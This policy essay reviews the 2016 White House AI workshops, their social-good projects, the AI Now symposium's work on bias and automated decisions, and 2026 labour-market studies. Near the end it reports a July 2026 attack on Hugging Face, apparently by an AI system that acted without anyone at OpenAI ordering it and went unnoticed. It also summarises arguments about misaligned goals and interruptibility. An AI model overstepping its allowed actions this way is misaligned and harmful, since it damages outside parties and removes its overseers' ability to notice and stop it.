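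The team published the first version, TREWScore, in 2015 after testing it on past intensive care records. It identified 85 percent of the patients who later went into septic shock, typically 28 hours beforehand, but it also flagged 33 percent of the patients who never did. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom go into shock, it would give 85 correct warnings and 297 false ones. A doctor who sees more than three false warnings for each correct one may start to ignore them all.

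A later version, TREWS, went into use at five hospitals from 2018. Scientific American reported that about 2,000 doctors, nurses and other staff used it in more than 760,000 patient encounters. Adams and colleagues published the main results in Nature Medicine in 2022. They studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone ordered antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points (about 19 percent) lower among those whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

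This is much better evidence than a test on old records, because it deals with real patients and with deaths. But nobody randomly assigned patients to a quick or slow response. Staff may have confirmed an alert sooner when the ward was well run or the diagnosis was easy, and those patients might have done better anyway. Adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Every patient in the comparison was in a hospital that had TREWS, so the study measured the value of answering an alert quickly, not of installing the system. Saria, the senior author, had founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells TREWS.

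One system's success is weak evidence that others will work. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model that Epic, a large supplier of health-record software, had sold to hundreds of hospitals. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. In 2025 the Cleveland Clinic announced that it was extending Bayesian Health's system to more of its hospitals. A rollout like that would be a good opportunity for a randomised trial, with hospitals adopting the system in random order.

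Kautz's project, nEmesis, had a more modest aim and a cleaner test. It looked for people who posted on Twitter from a restaurant and then mentioned symptoms of food poisoning within 72 hours. In Las Vegas, health officials compared inspections of restaurants that nEmesis had flagged with inspections of similar restaurants chosen in the usual way. The inspections based on nEmesis were 64 percent more effective at finding problem restaurants, though the number of illnesses they prevented is an estimate.

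### Patrols against poachers

Tambe's project, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), predicts poaching from rangers' records of where they have found snares and other signs of poachers. It combines this prediction with a plan based on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent will do.

Suppose a park has one patrol and two areas, and a poacher can expect to take animals worth 10 from the first area and 5 from the second if they are unguarded. If the patrol always guards the first area, the poacher goes to the second and takes 5. If the patrol guards the first area on two days out of three, chosen at random, and the second on the other days, the poacher can expect only about 3.3 in either place (10 × 1/3 or 5 × 2/3). That is the best the patrol can do against a poacher who calculates perfectly. Real poachers don't calculate perfectly, so PAWS instead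 uses a model of how poachers have behaved in the past.

The records are difficult to learn from. Rangers find snares only where they patrol, and they miss some even there, so an area with no recorded poaching may not have been searched. In some parks only about one record in 200 shows any poaching. A model that always predicted "no poaching" would be right 99.5 percent of the time but would never identify an area where poaching occurred. Tambe's team therefore had later versions estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, and used those estimates in planning patrols.

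The team tested those predictions in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, and found that the model could distinguish high-risk areas from low-risk ones in both. In 2020 the developers built PAWS into SMART, software that rangers in many countries already used to record their patrols, according to Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020). The researchers hoped to reach 600 parks, but a later trial in Belize involved illegal logging and poaching with guns, whereas previous tests had mostly involved snares. The researchers told SMART that this gave them "a whole new set of challenges".

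Finding more snares is useful because a snare that rangers remove can't kill any more animals. But the number found is a poor measure of success over time, because it rises both when rangers search better and when poachers set more snares. If PAWS deterred poachers, the number would eventually fall. To show that PAWS saves animals, researchers would need to count animals over several years, preferably in parks with and without PAWS.

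### Public good in the October 2016 report

The organisers started preparing an account for OSTP within days of the workshop, according to Polhemus (2016) in *Amy Greenwald Helps Coordinate The Inaugural Artificial Intelligence For Social Good Conference*. Wright (2016), in *The Future of AI*, still expected it that autumn. The account came out two months after the Obama administration left office and five months after the Council's October 2016 report, so the Council had to rely on other material, including the speakers' slides.

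Its chapter on public good mentions many of the same projects: traffic signals, anti-poaching patrols, and Berger-Wolf's software for recognising individual animals in tourists' photographs. It also covers work from elsewhere, such as a Stanford project that used satellite images to find poor areas.

In several places, the National Science and Technology Council described hopes as results. Citing Elster's slides, it wrote that AI at Walter Reed was already producing better outcomes, faster healing and lower costs for patients with severe combat wounds. His programme had used a tool for fungal infections since 2014, but Hager and colleagues gave no results for it. They wrote that the programme was still planning a clinical trial of another tool, for timing wound closure, which might improve outcomes by up to 68 percent and save $3.4 billion a year "once validated".

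The Council also wrote that predicting complications had reduced infections at Johns Hopkins. Its source was the 2015 TREWScore paper, which tested predictions on old records and so could not have shown a fall in infections.

The Council was more careful about AI tutoring. It reported that Navy recruits trained by an AI tutor often outperformed experts with seven to ten years' experience, and that early data suggested large wage gains for civilian workers, but it added that independent randomised trials should ideally confirm the results. It should have said the same about the hospital projects.

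The chapter made two recommendations. The first encouraged institutions to examine "whether and how" they could use AI responsibly to benefit society, and suggested that social justice organisations partner with AI researchers. The second asked federal agencies to release more data for training AI, possibly through an "Open Data for AI" initiative.

### Obstacles, and a call for lower standards

Data was also the first problem for many people at the workshop. To find families at risk, a researcher might need tax, police, school and health records, which different agencies hold under different laws. Hager and colleagues wanted shared platforms for combining these records. They also wanted better privacy protection, which such platforms would make more necessary.

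Few AI researchers knew how public agencies worked, and few officials had worked with researchers. In 2013 the University of Chicago started a fellowship that trained people for joint projects, and other universities copied it. But each city had its own data and problems, so a success in one did not transfer easily to another.

Universities and AI conferences also rewarded new methods more than evidence of benefit. A researcher can test a new method on a computer in time for the next conference deadline, but measuring whether it helps anyone may take years, and the leading conferences tended to send such work to less prestigious venues. This probably helps to explain why the projects in the report had better evidence that their predictions were accurate than that they helped people.

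Hager and colleagues made a stranger proposal in the chapter on cities, where they wrote that it was necessary "to lower the standards for testing novel AI technologies and transportation models", perhaps after addressing the "psychological concerns" that radical changes cause. The sentence before it is about research that could inform regulators before a full rollout, so they may have meant only that cities should allow small trials more readily. That would be reasonable for traffic signals, because a city can switch them back to the old plan.

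It is much less reasonable for self-driving cars, whose tests endanger people who never agreed to take part. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, a state that had attracted such tests with light regulation. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and the state's oversight. People who object to such tests have more than psychological concerns. The report's chapter on sustainability gives better advice, to monitor a new policy for unexpected side effects.

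The month the report came out, many of its authors helped run a three-day symposium at Stanford. The call for papers, in the Computing Community Consortium's *AAAI Symposium on AI for Social Good* (2017), covered "almost any real-world problem" that was important to society and that AI might solve. It stretched the idea of social good still further by adding security to the workshop's four themes, with examples such as random airport patrols and traps for hackers. But the organisers also asked for projects already used outside the laboratory, because problems often appeared only then. By 2020 the AAAI's main conference had a separate track for social impact, which gave researchers a more prestigious place to publish such work.

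## The New York symposium on social and economic impacts

OSTP held the last of its workshops, AI Now, at New York University on 7 July 2016. The organisers asked who would gain from AI over the next five to ten years, who would face the risks and who would decide. The co-chairs were Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who had also spoken in Seattle, and Meredith Whittaker, founder of Google's Open Research group, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016).

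According to the AI Now Institute, which the co-chairs founded afterwards, about 100 experts attended a closed daytime workshop and then a free public event that evening. The organisers gave them background papers on four subjects: inequality, labour, health care and ethics. The May announcement, which Silicon Valley Robotics (2016) reposted, had listed financial markets as a fifth. The organisers don't seem to have explained why they dropped it, though it would have been a good test case. In a public comment that MIRI reprinted, Stephen Smith of the AAAI warned that high-speed traders were already in an "arms race" to make decisions as fast as possible. He asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions so that people could oversee them.

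### Adverts, eye scans and care robots

Latanya Sweeney, who directed Harvard's Data Privacy Lab, told the evening audience about a reporter who had searched her name on Google and found an advert offering arrest records, although Sweeney had never been arrested. She tested other names and found that such adverts appeared more often beside names common among black people. Crawford and Calo (2016), in Nature that October, put the difference at 25 percent.

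Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America* explains the result by saying that people clicked on the adverts more often when they appeared beside a black name, so Google's system learned to show them there. That could happen without anyone at Google intending it. But Sweeney's original study did not establish whether the clicks, the advertiser or Google was responsible, and an outsider could not find out without Google's data.

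Sweeney said she had asked Google to fix the problem, but it "chose not to". She wanted algorithms to have some kind of warranty or be open to inspection, and suggested independent testing like the product reviews in Consumer Reports magazine. Her own study showed that outsiders can detect unfair results without seeing any code. However, she could not choose which adverts strangers saw beside her name, as a shopper can choose a different product after reading a bad review. She therefore wanted elected officials, not the technology, to control the standards, GeekWire reported.

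Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to detect eye disease from a million scans. He said that an independent panel reviewed the company's work in Britain, that British privacy rules were stricter than American ones, and that patients and doctors advised on its health projects. Sweeney replied, with some sarcasm, that he could have started much faster in the United States, where "you just get the data".

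In 2018 the eye project's researchers reported that their system matched leading specialists in deciding how urgently patients needed treatment. Suleyman's account of British oversight was too favourable. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that another London hospital trust, the Royal Free, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test a kidney-injury app. The trust had not properly told those patients. Britain's stricter rules did not prevent the transfer, but they gave the regulator grounds to act afterwards.

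Lucy Suchman, who studies how people interact with machines at Lancaster University, doubted that a robot could do "the work of care" at all. She recommended more inventive living arrangements for elderly people and better pay for carers. Her objection is strongest against robots sold as companions. A machine that lifts a patient out of bed doesn't have to care about anyone, and it may prevent back injuries among nurses. But her point about money applies to both kinds of robot, since a government that pays for robots has less to spend on wages.

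### Two kinds of biased data

Crawford, Whittaker and several colleagues published their summary of the symposium, *The AI Now Report*, on 22 September 2016. They distinguished two ways data can be biased. Data can give a false picture of the world because someone measured badly or left people out. For example, a city that finds potholes from smartphone reports will miss many in districts where few people own smartphones. Data can also be an accurate record of an unequal world, such as the promotion records of a company that has always promoted men over women.

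The two kinds of bias need different remedies. A city can correct the first kind by sending out inspectors. With the second kind, better records of promotions will only help a model copy the old pattern more exactly, so someone has to decide what the company should be doing instead. The co-chairs recognised that this is a political matter as much as a technical one. If Inverse's explanation of Sweeney's adverts is right, they belong to the second kind, because Google counted the clicks correctly.

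Real data often contain both kinds. The arrest records that ProPublica used to test COMPAS, for example, can't show how much of a gap between two groups comes from uneven policing and how much from differences in how people live.

Data can also mislead when it is measured accurately and reflects no unfair treatment. Crawford and Calo cite a model that predicted complications in pneumonia patients. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and following it would have meant sending them home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always put such patients straight into intensive care, which worked so well that few of them appeared in the data as needing further care. Only someone who knew the hospital's routine could have spotted the mistake.

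### Managed and judged by software

Most discussion of AI and work in 2016 was about machines replacing people, but the co-chairs also wrote about software that manages workers by setting their shifts, assigning their next task, tracking how fast they work and rating them. A shop can use it to save money by calling in staff only when it expects customers, but the staff then no longer know what they will earn next week. A driver who works through an app may be legally self-employed even though software controls which jobs they are offered and when their account is cut off.

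A 2024 EU directive has since dealt with part of this. It requires companies such as ride-hailing apps to tell workers about automated monitoring and decisions, and forbids them to dismiss anyone by algorithm alone. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

The co-chairs also wanted people to be told when a machine had made a decision about them and to be able to contest it. Crawford later asked for "equivalent due-process protections for algorithmic decisions as for human decisions", in the AI Now Institute's *AI experts want to end black box algorithms in government*. The right to contest a decision depends on the right to be told, because people rarely appeal against a decision they don't know about.

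The European Union had adopted a similar right a few months before the symposium, and it took effect in 2018. With some exceptions, people may refuse decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect them. Where an exception applies, they can usually ask for a human review. The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a company could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed this loophole by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

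American rules are patchier. Lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing loans since the 1970s, though Crawford and Calo complained that poor applicants are often left wondering why they were refused. No equivalent rule covers most other automated decisions. The Biden administration's 2024 memo required federal agencies to provide notice and an appeal when AI harmed someone's rights. The Trump administration's replacement kept the appeal but dropped the general duty to give notice.

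Appeals work well when a file contains an error, such as the wrong income or someone else's conviction. But even with better notice, an applicant whose data are all correct would have little to say against a model that is unfair to a whole group, because the unfairness is visible only across thousands of cases.

### The eight recommendations

The co-chairs' recommendations were, in short:

1. Give more people access to the data, computing power and training needed to build AI.
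2. Update labour standards for workplaces managed by AI, and study other ways to distribute income as repetitive work disappears.
3. Fund research on measuring accuracy and fairness, and on ways to notify people of automated decisions, correct errors and perhaps let people opt out.
4. Make clear that computer-fraud and copyright laws do not restrict research into AI accountability.
5. Fund research on measuring AI's social and economic effects in real use, and help government agencies apply the methods.
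6. Design systems together with the communities they affect.
7. Make the AI profession more diverse, in its people and in its academic disciplines.
8. Update codes of ethics for computer scientists and for the professions that use AI, such as medicine, and teach computing students about ethics and civil rights.

Most of these are aims rather than measures, so it would be hard to tell when anyone had achieved them. The fourth, however, names two laws and a specific problem.

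Researchers can test whether a job site treats women worse than men by creating pairs of false profiles that differ only in sex and comparing the results. Job sites' terms of service usually forbid false profiles. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to use a computer in ways that exceed one's authorisation, and prosecutors had sometimes applied it to people who broke a website's terms. A week before the symposium, Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and other researchers sued the government over the threat the law posed to their work.

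In 2020 a federal judge ruled in their case that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, when it held that a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money had not violated the Act, because he was allowed to use the database. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy protects people looking for security flaws more clearly than people looking for discrimination.

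Copyright law has changed less. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids breaking digital locks, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time. In 2024 the Librarian refused one for researchers who test generative AI for bias and other harmful output, largely because the main obstacle to their work seemed to be the companies' own terms and account bans. Facebook imposed such a ban in 2021, when it shut the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts. Auditors are now much less likely to face prosecution than in 2016, but companies can still ban or sue them, and the fourth recommendation would not have prevented that.

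### Furman's forecast

Jason Furman, who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, spoke at the university that morning. He saw "little reason to believe" that AI would affect the economy very differently from earlier technologies, according to an excerpt in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. He didn't find this reassuring, because recent technologies had helped increase inequality and push people out of the workforce. He expected most people who wanted work to find it, but feared that many would keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay. Washington Examiner's *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016) reported that he rejected a universal basic income as giving up on workers' ability to adapt, and preferred education, training and help with finding jobs.

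The co-chairs repeated his estimate that automation would put serious pressure on 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40, and 4 percent of those paying more than $40.

The figures came from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford. They asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations machines could take over completely, trained a model on the answers, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Furman's staff then sorted the occupations by wage. The Executive Office of the President's December 2016 report described the results as shares of jobs, but the axis of its chart is labelled "Median Probability of Automation". Furman's slides from that month, *Is This Time Different?* (2016), use the same label.

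These are different quantities. Suppose a wage band has five occupations of equal size, with probabilities of 20, 40, 83, 90 and 95 percent. The median is 83 percent, but only three of the five, or 60 percent of the jobs, have a high probability. The label seems likely to be right, and if it is, the White House and the co-chairs both misdescribed the number.

The probabilities also concerned what machines would be technically able to do within a decade or two, whether or not employers would choose to use them. Researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, pointed out that machines take over individual tasks and most occupations combine several. They estimated only 9 percent of American jobs were at risk of disappearing completely, compared with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent.

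"Pressure" is too vague to test, but Furman's staff estimated more specifically that self-driving vehicles threatened 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs, including at least 80 percent of the 1.68 million heavy truck driving jobs. They said the change might take decades. By 2024 the number of heavy truck drivers had risen to more than two million.

### The labour market in 2026

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–19 trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 percent. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The decline is mostly due to companies having stopped hiring rather than to layoffs. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026)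 describes computer science graduates facing a job market as hard as in a major recession.

This is nearly the reverse of what the White House expected. The OECD researchers had estimated that 1 percent of Americans with at least a bachelor's degree held highly automatable jobs, compared with 44 percent of those who had not finished high school.

The study doesn't show that AI caused the shortfall. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed, according to the study. The timing supports this, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised any work around it. RAISE US also has an interest in the subject. It has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

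A better test compares jobs in which people use AI a lot with jobs in which they don't, since interest rates affect both. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) did this for 321 occupations, using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7 percent lower in the heavily exposed occupations, and the lowest-paid quarter of workers were affected most. That is close to what Furman feared. However, low-paid workers had received unusually large wage increases just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be a return to normal.

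*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) also examined workers' ages. In the most exposed occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for changes affecting each company as a whole. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall, which may be why Edlich and Slok found no effect in the totals. This is the best evidence that AI has reduced hiring, but it concerns one age group and can't account for 1.5 million missing jobs.

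Forecasters still expect low-paid workers to lose the most. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 70 percent of declining employment could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce. The policy debate has also changed little. Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment and create jobs in care and education rather than rely on cash payments, much as Furman preferred training to a basic income.

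### Present harms and long-term risk

The co-chairs chose to focus on the near term over what they called "speculative futures". Crawford and Calo made the case more fully in Nature, arguing that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI with no agreed method for measuring its lasting effects on people. They said public debate focused instead on whether machines might one day rule the world and on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. They wanted researchers to study each system in its social setting, from conception to regulation, and to ask whether anyone should build it at all.

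They were right about the lack of methods, but they gave less evidence that fears about the future were the reason. Those fears hardly distracted the White House, at least. Only one of its five workshops was about safety and control, and President Obama said he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats.

People who worked on long-term risk also rejected the Hollywood version of it. Nate Soares of MIRI told the White House that the danger was a machine that pursued its goals "all too well" when those goals did not match what people intended, rather than one that rebelled against its programming. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, explained that developers give an AI system a goal without specifying how to reach it, so it may find a way they would never have accepted. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed research on supervising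 such systems and on making sure people could always interrupt them. Soares, like most commenters, opposed broad regulation, and both camps mainly asked for research funding.

The US Chamber of Commerce dismissed the concern. Tim Day, one of its officials, wrote that "AI operates within the parameters that humans permit." The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI ordered, is hard to reconcile with that claim and fits Aguirre's description much better. The attack also shows a practical difficulty with Bostrom's proposal, because a company can't interrupt an attack it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI says it had not noticed this one.

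The attack weakens the division between present and speculative harms, since a problem that Crawford and Calo's opponents were studying in theory has now harmed a real company. It does not prove that AI will permanently escape human control. It also does not make Crawford and Calo's concerns less urgent, because unfair risk scores still harm defendants even though other AI systems have become dangerous in a different way.

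### The companies and the institute

Google and Microsoft supported the symposium and employed its co-chairs. Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) said that Crawford had joined the event to "represent Microsoft". None of the eight recommendations would have stopped either company from selling anything, and a critic could reasonably suspect that the companies preferred to discuss research and ethics codes rather than binding rules.

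However, Sweeney criticised Google from the stage, and the fourth recommendation would have helped outsiders investigate both companies. The co-chairs also became bolder while they still had these employers. In an October 2017 report supported by the MacArthur Foundation, the AI Now Institute (2017) called on courts, schools, hospitals and welfare agencies to immediately stop using "black box" systems, which outsiders cannot examine. The institute, founded by Crawford and Whittaker, formally opened at New York University the next month. In the institute's *AI Now 2018 Report* (2018), the founders described it as the first university research centre devoted specifically to AI's social significance.

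Whittaker helped to organise a walkout by Google employees in November 2018. The following spring, she said the company had told her to give up her work at the institute if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against her. She left the company in July 2019.

The institute has since become independent of the university. Its leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, both advised Lina Khan at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Artificial Power* (2025), they and a colleague treated the dominance of a few AI companies as the central problem and called for stronger worker organising and for rules that do not depend on the companies' promises.
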